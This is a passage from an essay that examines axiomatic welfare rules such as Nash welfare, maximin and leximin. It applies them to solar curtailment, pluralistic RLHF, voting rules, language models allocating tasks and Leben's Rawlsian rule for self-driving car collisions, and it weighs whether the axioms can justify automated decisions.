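| Proportional fairness (Nash welfare) | 6 | 3 | 5 |

### From comparisons to a rule

The first row suits an operator who knows that losing a kilowatt harms both households equally. Minimizing the total harm then means rejecting as few kilowatts as possible, so she rejects 3 of Ben's and none of Ann's, because each kilowatt of Ben's that she rejects makes room for two of Ann's. The result depends on what she knows. If losing a kilowatt harms Ben three times as much as Ann, the same rule has her accept all 4 of Ben's kilowatts and only 4 of Ann's.

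If she has no idea how the losses per kilowatt compare, she uses Nash welfare, as before. If receiving no electricity is accepted as the benchmark, the highest product available is 6 times 3. Engineers call this split *proportionally fair* because no other feasible split raises one household's amount by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. They share Internet capacity by the same rule.

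For an operator who can tell only which household suffers more, maximin leads to equal curtailment if she assumes that whoever loses more kilowatts suffers more. That assumption is debatable here, since 2 kilowatts are half of Ben's output and a fifth of Ann's. She also considers only the losses from curtailment, so she would treat Ann and Ben as equals even if Ann were much richer.

Hall and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure with four steps:

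1. List the feasible options and describe what each one costs each person.
2. Decide which comparisons between people the evidence supports.
3. Settle what those comparisons leave open, such as whether everyone counts equally and which outcome serves as the benchmark.
4. Compute the best option, and publish the assumptions along with it.

The last step may be the most useful in practice. If an operator says she added up losses because all the households have identical panels and face the same tariff, Ben can object that his tariff is different. The second step needs the most scrutiny because it largely determines who gets what. An operator under pressure to minimize wasted electricity has a motive to judge everyone's losses comparable.

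*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) also assumes that households' losses are not comparable, but it rejects the Nash product because it can discourage investment. For example, suppose two households could each sell 10 kilowatts if the other sold nothing, and the product is highest when each sells 7.5. An upgrade then lets the grid accept 10 from the first and 7 from the second. This raises the product from about 56 to 70, so maximizing it means the second household sells half a kilowatt less than before, even though the upgrade could have helped both.

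They prefer the *Kalai–Smorodinsky rule*, which moves every household the same fraction of the way from its fallback to the most it could get, as far as the grid allows. After the upgrade, each household would sell about 7.7 kilowatts if the limits between the extreme cases are straight lines.

Matt and colleagues show that several curtailment schemes from the engineering literature are this rule with different reference points. If Ann's and Ben's fallback is zero and their upper point is what their panels can generate, they get 6.67 and 2.67 kilowatts. If the fallback is instead their own consumption, say 4 and 1 kilowatts, they get 7 and 2.5. If the fallback is the same number of kilowatts below what each household's panels can generate, they get 8 and 2, which is equal curtailment again.

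This is a tidy unification, but the rule settles little, because the upper point may be an entitlement that the operator sets. If she can choose entitlements freely, she can justify any split that wastes no capacity. The dispute over fairness then becomes a dispute over what each household is entitled to. That is probably a better question to put to a regulator than which formula to use, but the axioms don't determine the entitlements.

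### Measuring what a household loses

The operator can't observe how much curtailment harms a household, and people may exaggerate if she asks, so she needs a proxy she can measure, such as kilowatts. Hall and colleagues propose that a proxy is good enough if every rule available to her would rank the options in the same order using the proxy as it would using the true harm.

How demanding the test is depends on the comparisons she relies on. To add up losses, she needs a proxy that measures everyone's true losses in one common unit. For Nash welfare, it is enough that each household's measured gains over the benchmark are proportional to its true gains, and the proportion may differ from one household to the next. (It is also enough if they are proportional to some power of the true gains, as long as the power is the same for everyone.)

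Generated kilowatts can fail even the weaker version. In a given hour, each of the first 2 kilowatts might save a household 30 pence, because it would otherwise have bought that electricity, while each further kilowatt earns 8 pence as exports. Going from 2 to 4 kilowatts then doubles the proxy but raises the household's gain only from 60 pence to 76. To avoid this, Hall and colleagues suggest measuring exports from the point where the household exports nothing, because every exported kilowatt earns the same.

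The operator can't check any of this directly because she doesn't know the true costs, so she has to argue from what she knows about tariffs and household demand. The new benchmark also changes the allocation. With own consumption of 4 and 1 as the starting point, the Nash rule gives Ann 7 kilowatts and Ben 2.5, instead of 6 and 3. Ben loses half a kilowatt because exports are easier to measure, and he shouldn't have to accept that reason without a further argument that people are entitled to their own consumption first.

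### Decisions that repeat

A controller makes such choices repeatedly, which raises the question of how to compare costs across rounds. Hall and colleagues describe a task that two people have to do twice. Each time, one person can do it alone at a cost of 10, or they can split it at a cost of 8 each. An official who applies maximin to the costs can do so for each round or for the total, and can use either expected or actual costs.

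| Policy | Each round, expected | Each round, actual | Total, expected | Total, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split it both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Ann first, then Ben | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss once for who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Splitting scores best in the second column, even though it leaves each person with a total cost of 16 and taking turns would leave each with 10. In the first and third columns, tossing a coin each time does as well as any other policy, even though half the time one person ends up doing everything. Only the last column ranks the coin toss below the two policies that guarantee turns. If the official added up costs instead of using maximin, all four methods would agree. This is the same dispute as Diamond's over the coin toss, except that a controller decides again and can compensate whoever was unlucky.

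To do so, it has to keep a record of what has happened to each person. Hall and colleagues simulated a transit operator dividing four spare buses between a city and a suburb. When the operator planned by expected benefits, the two areas ended up nearly equal in a typical week but far apart in a week when the city was busy every day. When the operator judged by actual totals, the gap was much smaller in both weeks, because it kept adjusting to what each area had already received.

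Planning ahead does not guarantee this kind of compensation. Many controllers make a plan for the coming hours, carry out only the first step, and then plan again. In a simulation of household batteries, the maximin plan gave one household no electricity from the grid at first and made up for it later. If the controller replans before then, the household may never be compensated. In another run, a line lost capacity, and the maximin plan spread the burden across all the households. But when the controller ran, replanning at each step, the household with the largest load behind that line bore even more of the burden than it did under the sum, and total costs were 13 per cent higher.

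### Training a language model on people who disagree

Developers of chatbots also must choose one policy for many people, and they usually know less about those people than the grid operator does. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose which of two answers to a prompt they prefer. The developer trains a *reward model* to give answers scores that predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without changing its behavior too much.

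The usual method pools everyone's comparisons, so the reward model has to fit the average probability, across all annotators, of preferring one answer to another (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, 2026). Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a simple case where pooling fails. Half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half at 0, 1/2 and 1. Every pair of answers is tied in the pooled data, so the data don't identify B as the compromise. If the developer learns a separate reward for each group from that group's data, both maximin and Nash welfare select B. The sum of the two rewards still doesn't, because it is 1 for every answer.

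Keeping the groups apart helps only if their rewards are comparable, and choices alone don't make them so. In the standard model, the probability that someone prefers the first answer depends on the difference between its reward and the second's:

1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

A difference of 1 between two rewards means a 73 per cent chance that a rater prefers the response with the higher reward, and a difference of 4 means 98 per cent. Adding the same number to both rewards does not change this chance, so the zero point is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against interpreting a reward model's raw score as "an absolute utility".

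The unit of reward also differs between people. The formula assumes that people's choices reflect their utilities plus random noise, and it measures utility in units of that noise. Suppose a better answer is worth 2 units to both Ann and Ben, but Ann's choices are four times as noisy as Ben's. She might pick it 73 per cent of the time and he 98 per cent. The inferred difference in reward is then 1 for her and 4 for him, so adding up rewards gives Ben four times Ann's weight because he chooses more consistently.

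All three rules are vulnerable to this. Suppose the inferred rewards for two groups are (−1, 4) for one answer and (1, 1) for another.

- The sum favours the first answer, by 3 to 2. If the first group's rewards should be three times as large, it favours the second, by 4 to 1.
- Maximin favours the second answer. Adding 3 to all the first group's rewards changes none of that group's predicted choices, but maximin then favours the first answer.
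- Nash welfare needs positive numbers, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward. With a constant of 2, the second answer wins by 9 to 6. With 10, the first wins by 126 to 121.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the constant cancels out of every comparison but can still change which policy is best. The larger the constant, the more the product behaves like the sum, so the constant partly determines how much priority the worse-off group gets. By the earlier results, a developer who takes the missing scale seriously should multiply gains over some benchmark, perhaps the chatbot's answers before training. She would then have to defend that benchmark, as the grid operator does.

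### What the methods achieve

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a chatbot trained on one pooled reward must serve a group less well than a chatbot trained for that group alone. The guaranteed shortfall is larger for groups with unusual preferences and for groups that make up a small share of the data. They call this an impossibility result, though any compromise between groups that disagree will serve at least one of them less well than its own model would.

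The method doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Training then follows maximin by improving the chatbot at each step for the group it currently serves worst, much like the minimax training of classifiers.

The main tests used an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 in place of human annotators. With two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, this fell to 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In three tests with a single reward model, minority users preferred the trained chatbot to the untrained one 45 or 46 per cent of the time. With maximin, they preferred it 56 to 60 per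 cent of the time, and the majority's results also improved slightly.

Those gains are large, but it isn't clear that maximin caused them. Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with pooled rewards, not with a sum of the separate rewards, so much of the improvement may come from distinguishing the groups. The groups were also simulated, and the tests used only 50 prompts. A developer who uses maximin is also still weighting the groups. *MPO* (2025) treats maximin, like the earlier minimax training, as a weighted sum with the least favourable weights, and here those weights depend on the arbitrary zero point of each group's reward scale.

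Zhong and colleagues focus on how much data the developer needs. They assume that the parties' rewards depend on a few shared features, so a party with few comparisons can benefit from everyone else's. Their algorithm judges each policy by the least favourable rewards that fit the data, so it doesn't favour a policy just because there is little data about it. They prove that the resulting loss of welfare shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, provided the data cover the relevant answers and people report honestly.

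Honesty is a strong assumption when people's reports determine the outcome. Zhong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that people can manipulate such procedures, including this one. Park, Liu and colleagues had tried to prevent this with payments in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024). Each person shows how much they like the possible answers by dividing a total probability of 1 among them, and pays a charge designed to make honesty the best strategy.

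Both parts of this design supply the comparisons between people's utilities that ordinary feedback lacks. Everyone has the same total to distribute, much as relative utilitarianism gives everyone the same range. The payments work because the model measures people's dissatisfaction with the outcome in the same unit as the charge, so their utilities can be added. A familiar drawback is that a charge that deters a poor annotator from exaggerating may not deter a rich one.

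### Voting rules for a chosen p

Rankings can also support a welfare rule if one knows roughly how utilities are distributed. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, ask which voting rule gives the highest expected generalised mean of voters' utilities when voters submit only rankings. They assume that these utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, which favours no candidate.

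They prove that, for any finite p and a large electorate, no rule does better than a *positional scoring rule*, which gives a candidate a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. The points for a place should equal the expected value of g(u), where u is the utility of the candidate in that place and g is the power or logarithm in the formula for the generalised mean.

With three candidates and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best scores for p = 1 are 1, 1/2 and 0, which is the Borda count. For p = 0 they are 1, 2/3 and 0. A lower p raises the score for second place because avoiding a bad outcome matters more than getting the best one. If 55 voters rank the candidates A, B, C and 45 rank them C, B, A, then A wins under the first set of scores, 55 points to B's 50. Under the second set, B wins with about 67 points. B is the compromise that pooled comparisons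 could not identify, but it can be identified from voters' rankings because nobody puts it last.

As p rises without limit, the best rule approaches plurality voting, where only first places count. As p falls to the other extreme, it approaches the veto rule, which gives a point for every place except the last. This second result requires that utilities can't come arbitrarily close to zero.

In simulations with 100 voters and 20 candidates, no standard rule did well for every p, and the optimal scores often led to much higher welfare. Armstrong and Mattei also dropped the assumption of independence by placing voters and candidates at random in a space, with voters preferring nearby candidates. The best scores then differed considerably from those given by the formula, and in one such setting the Borda count was about as good as anything they found for every p they tried. Real electorates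 probably resemble the spatial case more than the independent one.

Voting rules can also pick the winner at random, with chances proportional to points. If voters are independent, the best of these rules for every p is to draw one voter and elect that person's favourite. This gives voters no reason to lie, but it achieved far less welfare than the deterministic rules.

The theorem depends on comparisons between voters' utilities, which the ballots do not contain. Armstrong and Mattei assume that everyone's utilities come from the same distribution, so a first place is worth the same, on average, to every voter.

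### Language models as allocators

Developers can choose a welfare rule for training, but a trained model may itself allocate resources, following whatever rule it has picked up. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models distribute tasks among 12 smaller models of varying ability. They defined a recipient's welfare as the number of tasks it received. They measured efficiency by correct answers per unit of computing cost and fairness by 1 minus the Gini index, then multiplied the two.

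The 20 models scored between 18.0 and 30.1. Always choosing the recipient with the fewest tasks so far scored 36.5, and choosing at random scored 27.6, more than 15 of the models. A high rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard did not predict a high score, and GPT-5, which was near the top of that leaderboard, came last. The models date from 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

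Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian leaning, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The models concentrated tasks on a few recipients, with fairness scores between 0.42 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 for random choice. But moving a task from one recipient to another doesn't change the total number of tasks, so someone maximizing total welfare as Shi and colleagues define it would have no reason to favour more able recipients. The models instead favoured output, though a simple rule that picked recipients by past performance was almost twice as efficient as the most efficient model.

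The models' choices were also easy to shift. Limiting the length of their answers made the distribution more unequal, and adding threats or temptations to the prompts made it more equal.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a different tendency in models that allocated indivisible goods among people. They prioritized *envy-freeness*, which means that nobody would rather have someone else's share, over helping the worst off. Like the human participants, all the models would violate strong Pareto by throwing away a good of little value to anyone if handing it out would cause envy.

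No welfare ordering can represent a concern with envy, because whether Ann envies Ben depends on how much she would value his share, and the utility vector contains only how well off she is with her own. So it may be a mistake to ask which p a language model follows. The answer could depend on whether the model is handing out tasks or dividing goods, and on the wording of the request.

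## Whether the axioms justify automated decisions

A grid operator can defend the Nash product with one theorem, and an engineer who programs leximin into a car can cite another. The theorems do not contradict each other, because each shows only that anyone who accepts certain axioms must accept a certain rule. It follows that anyone who is sure the rule is wrong must reject at least one of those axioms.

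Anyone who accepts strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity, for example, has to accept leximin, and so has to prefer utilities of (2, 3, 3) to (1, 100, 100). Suppose an official thinks leximin has at most a 5 per cent chance of being right. She must then think there is at most a 5 per cent chance that all three axioms are right together. The chances she gives to each axiom being wrong must therefore add up to at least 95 per cent, so she must give at least one axiom a chance of about 32 per cent or more of being wrong. Hammond equity is the obvious candidate, but doubting it most is her own moral judgement, because the theorem doesn't identify which axiom is wrong.

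Adler, for example, rejects sufficiency rules because they violate the Pigou–Dalton principle. But given Nebel's proof with four people, Adler can keep unit invariance only by dropping one of his other axioms, and that axiom might be Pigou–Dalton.

Automation makes this kind of checking more urgent. An official who accepts leximin in general may still hesitate when she has to choose (2, 3, 3). A program that applies leximin will select it automatically, so the designer has to look for such implications before the program runs.

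### The case for stating axioms

Engineers already decide who gets what, and Hall and colleagues think industry norms and conventions mostly drive their choices. Any fairness index compares people's gains and losses, even if the engineer who picked it has not thought about those comparisons. With axioms, she has to state what she requires, and she can rule out demonstrable mistakes, such as choosing an option that is worse for everybody. Hall and colleagues want standards for certifying that a system meets society's demands, much as engineers already certify that a controller is stable.

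Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, add that a designer who writes down a welfare function must decide how to balance equity against efficiency. In their mortgage example, a bank predicts how likely each applicant is to repay, then sets loan amounts to maximise the applicants' welfare. A loan might be worth its amount multiplied by the chance of repayment. The designer can also combine the two steps by training the predictor to minimise prediction errors minus λ times welfare.

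An auditor could check every part of this, which is an advantage over a system that learned its priorities from past decisions. But the axioms give no guidance on two choices. One is the value of λ, which, like the welfare floor τ for classifiers, sets how much welfare matters relative to accuracy. The other is the list of people who count, since anonymity requires equal treatment of everyone on the list but doesn't determine who belongs on it. Chen and Hooker say that the list might include the bank, its shareholders and the wider community, but for simplicity they count only the applicants, which leaves out the bank's losses.

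### Rules outside the generalised means

Some supporters of the axiomatic approach claim that it does more than add clarity. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* concludes that the generalised means are "effectively the only reasonable family" of welfare or malfare functions. One way to test this claim is to list the axioms that each alternative violates.

| Rule | Axiom it gives up | What its supporters get in return |
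|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Continuity | Absolute priority for the worst off, without violating strong Pareto |
| Gini rules | Separability | Concern for gaps across the whole group |
| Sufficiency rules | Unit invariance, and in some versions continuity | Priority only for people below a threshold |
| Kolm–Pollak rules | Unit invariance | Priority for the worse off even when some lives are bad |
| Relative utilitarianism | Independence | A ranking that needs no direct comparisons between people |

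Leximin gives up continuity, which is a serious loss for a machine that works with noisy data. The Gini rules need information about people the decision doesn't affect, which is inconvenient, but it is reasonable to care about inequality across a whole society. Sufficiency and Kolm–Pollak rules give up unit invariance, which, as Nebel argued, does not follow from how we measure welfare.

Unit invariance is even harder to defend for the error rates that Cousins's method often handles. It is plausible for a loss such as cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, because the choice between measuring that loss in bits or nats is arbitrary. An error rate is a share of people, so it has no arbitrary unit. If every group's error rate doubles, the model misjudges twice as many people, and a regulator may have good reason to respond differently.

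Suppose a decision-maker adds up two groups' error rates, counting every percentage point above 5 four times, and prefers the lower score. She prefers rates of 1 and 4 per cent, which score 5, to rates of 3 and 3, which score 6. If all the rates double, she prefers the equal rates, because 6 and 6 score 18 while 2 and 8 score 19. This violates the axiom that multiplying all the rates by the same number should not change their ranking, yet she can coherently want no group's error rate to be far above 5 per cent.

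Even maximin, which Cousins treats as one end of the family, violates the strict Pareto condition used in the derivation. His theorem holds for anyone who accepts all its axioms, but several reasonable people in the table do not accept them all. Calling the family the only reasonable one assumes that those people are wrong.

### A rule for unavoidable collisions

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule for when a self-driving car cannot avoid endangering someone. The car estimates each person's chance of surviving each possible action, then takes the action a self-interested person would agree to in a fair bargaining position like Rawls's.

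Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. The car can slow down, which will probably kill the pedestrians, or swerve into a wall, which will probably kill the passenger.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected survivors |
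|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |

The car picks the action with the higher minimum chance. If the minimums tie, it compares the next lowest chances, and if every chance ties, it chooses at random. Here the lowest chances are 0.05 and 0.01, so the car slows down and hits the pedestrians. Leben suggested that this way of breaking ties might be his one original contribution to moral theory, but the philosopher Geoff Keeling, who rejected the proposal in 2018, noted that the rule is leximin.

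With only one pedestrian, every rule that satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity would agree with Leben, since chances of 0.05 and 0.99 are better than 0.01 and 0.99. With four, the lowest chance rises by 4 percentage points, but three other people each lose 94 points. A generalised mean of the chances would make the car slow down only if its exponent p were below about −0.82. Leximin would make it slow down even with a hundred pedestrians.

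Leben replies to the charge that this is counterintuitive by arguing that we might favour maximin if we really did not know who we would be in the collision, and that any moral rule, if followed consistently, sometimes gives counterintuitive results. The second point is true but proves little, because it could be used to defend almost any rule. Someone who is more confident that the car should swerve than that Hammond equity is correct has a good reason to give up the axiom.

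The first reply depends on what people behind the veil would choose. If they were equally likely to be any of the five, their chance of survival would be about 24 per cent if the car slowed down and 79 per cent if it swerved. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that they would use maximin instead. But his rule already relies on probabilities of survival, so he needs to explain why people behind the veil may consider those and not their chances of being the passenger. Moehler argues that Rawls withheld the chances of being any particular person to express a moral ideal. That would explain the difference, but Leben could then no longer derive the rule from self-interest alone.

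Keeling raises a related difficulty. Rawls's parties distribute primary goods, and while survival may be one of these, a *probability* of survival is not obviously one. The parties are choosing between gambles, and this affects the result. Suppose it were certain that slowing down would kill all four pedestrians and that swerving would kill the passenger. Writing 1 for life and 0 for death, the sorted outcomes are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for slowing down and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) for swerving. The lowest entries tie and the second-lowest is higher for swerving, so leximin now saves the four pedestrians. Better information therefore reverses the decision, even though it only confirms the outcomes that were already most likely on the car's estimates.

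Keeling also appeals to the Archimedean property of expected utility theory. If a person prefers a pleasant outing to staying at home, and staying at home to death, then she should still choose the outing when it carries a small enough chance of death. Under maximin she should stay at home however small that chance is, which is also the objection Harsanyi raised with his example of the flight to Chicago. A defender of Leben could reasonably answer that a fair rule for distributing risks between people need not match how one person handles risks to herself, but would then have to give up the argument from what a self-interested person would agree to.

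The rule also favours people who are more vulnerable. If better airbags raised the passenger's chance of surviving a crash into the wall from 1 per cent to 6, the car would swerve, and her chance of survival would fall from 99 per cent to 6. Leben replies that such dilemmas are rare, so people would still benefit from protecting themselves. He is probably right about incentives, but it is still odd that a small safety improvement in her car would make the passenger much more likely to die.

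Keeling's objections seem decisive against using leximin on survival chances, but they do not show that the car should maximise expected survivors. The car would also swerve here under rules that give moderate priority to the worst off. Those rules would lead to a different choice from maximising expected survivors only when the numbers were closer.

### Cases a system will never meet

Many of the theorems require axioms to hold for every conceivable profile, but a mortgage system or a grid controller handles only a narrow range of them. If a lender's applicants would all stay above $20,000, the earlier rule with a poverty line gives the same decisions as the plain sum. Unit invariance still excludes that rule because of incomes the lender never sees.

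The defence of a wide domain is that nobody can list in advance every profile a system will meet. The lender may expand into a poorer region, or another firm may buy the software. General axioms then protect people whom the designer did not have in mind. This is a good reason to test a rule on unfamiliar profiles, but a weaker reason to require a single rule for all of them. Chen and Hooker say that the right welfare function depends on the application. If a designer restricts the profiles to those her system can meet, more rules may satisfy the same axioms, so she can no longer claim that hers is the only one that does.

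Narrow scope causes a different problem when several systems affect the same people. Suppose a bank can give Ann and Ben utilities of (3, 3) or (2, 8), a clinic can give them (3, 3) or (8, 2), and the utilities add up. If both organisations use leximin, each chooses (3, 3), for a total of (6, 6). If both had chosen the unequal option, Ann and Ben would each have had 10. An auditor could certify both systems without finding anything wrong, because neither system records what the other does. Rawls restricted the difference principle to a society's basic institutions, and this problem is one reason the restriction matters for engineers who borrow the principle.

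### Errors in the measurements

A certificate that a system maximises Nash welfare shows only that it does so for the utilities entered into it. If those utilities are wrong, the system will maximise the wrong thing, and the axiomatic theorem behind Nash welfare may make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

Rules that give priority to the worse off are especially sensitive to errors in those people's utility figures. In the original example, person 1 has 1 under X and person 3 has 9. Under the product rule, a small error in person 1's figure affects the result nine times as much as the same error in person 3's, and under the harmonic mean, 81 times as much. The official's figures for the worse off may also be the least accurate, if people who are badly off are harder to survey.

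Leben's rule is even more fragile, because any difference between the two lowest chances of survival can decide the choice. The manufacturer would need records of roughly 140 people in each kind of crash for a gap between survival rates of 5 and 1 per cent to exceed the usual 95 per cent margin of error, and about 360,000 for a gap between 5 and 4.9 per cent. Under leximin, either gap would be decisive, with four lives at stake.

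Hall and colleagues answer part of this worry with continuity. If a rule is continuous, small random errors in measurement can change the decision only between options that the rule rates as almost equally good. Continuity doesn't help if the measurements are consistently wrong about one group, as when a lender assumes that a refusal hurts everyone equally.

Another reply is that an explicit rule at least lets people work out which errors would matter. Under the product rule, Z beats X unless person 1's true level under X is above about 2.04. The official can publish that figure and ask whether person 1 might be that well off, which she couldn't do with an unwritten rule. This objection therefore seems to count against the certificate more than against the axioms.

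### Rights and procedures

Sen's torture example showed that a ranking by utilities ignores how people came to have them. The collision table likewise does not record whether the pedestrians ran out against a red light, or whether the passenger had told the car to speed. Leben's rule can use more information about welfare, and he allows that a designer could include how many years of healthy life each person has left. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that people might then have to carry devices that broadcast this to passing cars, which would have considerable social drawbacks. Fault is harder to include, because it is not a fact about how well off anyone will be.

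Chen and Hooker's approach lets designers add constraints to the optimisation, which suggests a way to accommodate rights. Designers could rule out certain actions first and then maximise welfare among those that remain. For example, they could forbid a car to steer towards someone who would otherwise be safe. This works if the constraint is absolute. If a large enough benefit can outweigh it, designers have to choose that threshold without guidance from the welfare axioms.

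Leben's later book *AI Fairness* (2025), about systems that make decisions on things like loans and hiring, also relies on principles that no welfare function can express. It still draws on Rawls. According to Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, the book's core principles include autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact. They require systems to reach a minimum level of accuracy, avoid irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity. Leben also asks whether a system should use facts such as how long someone charges a phone at night.

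Suppose two lenders approve the same applicants, but only one considers their phone-charging habits. If every applicant is equally well off under either lender, Pareto indifference requires ranking the two lenders' policies as equally good. Someone who objects to the use of phone-charging data can still accept the axiom as a judgement about welfare only, but then a welfare function by itself can't justify the lending decision.

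People also care about how an organisation reaches a decision. Hall and colleagues cite research showing that whether people accept an allocation depends on the procedure as well as on who gets what. An applicant may reasonably want an explanation and a chance to appeal even if neither would change the result.

### Who may choose the axioms

Someone has to choose between the rules in the earlier table, and the choice affects people who had no part in it. Existing law provides some authority for choosing, but different laws can favour different rules. Hall and colleagues observe that legal support for renewable energy favours turning away as little solar power as possible, while rules on equal access to the grid favour spreading the losses evenly.

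In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) denies that this is fundamentally a political question. He thinks morality evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that some solutions are objectively better than others. He compares designing a moral algorithm to building a bridge, where people can learn from different traditions, but whether the bridge stands does not depend on those traditions. He warns that if no solution were objectively better, each group would lobby for its own favourite principles. He argues that maximin is the most effective solution, and that other principles often lead to uncooperative results.

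The prisoner's dilemma is a standard test. Suppose two prisoners each get 4 years if both stay silent and 5 if both betray each other. If only one betrays, he goes free and the other gets 6 years. The sum favours a single betrayal, which has the lowest total, 6 years, but the silent prisoner would not agree to it because he would do better if both betrayed. Maximin favours mutual silence, as Leben would want. Nash welfare with mutual betrayal as the benchmark also favours it, because mutual silence is the only outcome that leaves both prisoners better off. The test therefore counts against the sum but does not favour maximin over Nash welfare.

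It may even count against maximin in the collision case. If people are as likely to be any of the five as any other, they all have a better chance of surviving when cars swerve, so self-interested people would agree to a rule that cars should swerve. The comparison with bridges also assumes that we know what morality is for. A builder and her client can agree that a bridge should carry traffic, but people who disagree about p disagree about what the rule should achieve.

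Participatory design gives the choice to the people affected, such as the food charity's donors and recipients. Leben worries that systems based on human judgements will reproduce human biases, such as favouring people who are familiar to us. Participants will also disagree, so the organisers need a rule for combining their views, and Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of axioms as it does to any other rankings. Participation can still be worthwhile. Democracies face the same difficulty with constitutions, and people accept the results partly because they had a say and can try to change them later. But the organisers also need to defend their choice of procedure.

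Ariel Procaccia, one of the computer scientists who tested how to learn a welfare function from the charity's data, thinks axioms should have the more modest role of explaining solutions. For instance, the grid operator can tell Ben that his 3 kilowatts and Ann's 6 are proportionally fair. Ben can check the percentages without following a proof, and it doesn't matter whether other rules have the same property.

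Explaining decisions seems the best use of axioms when a system is accountable to the people it affects, but an accurate explanation can still fail to justify a decision. After a collision, a manufacturer could truthfully tell the pedestrians' families that no other action would have given the person in most danger a better chance, and the families could still ask who decided that only that person's chance counted.
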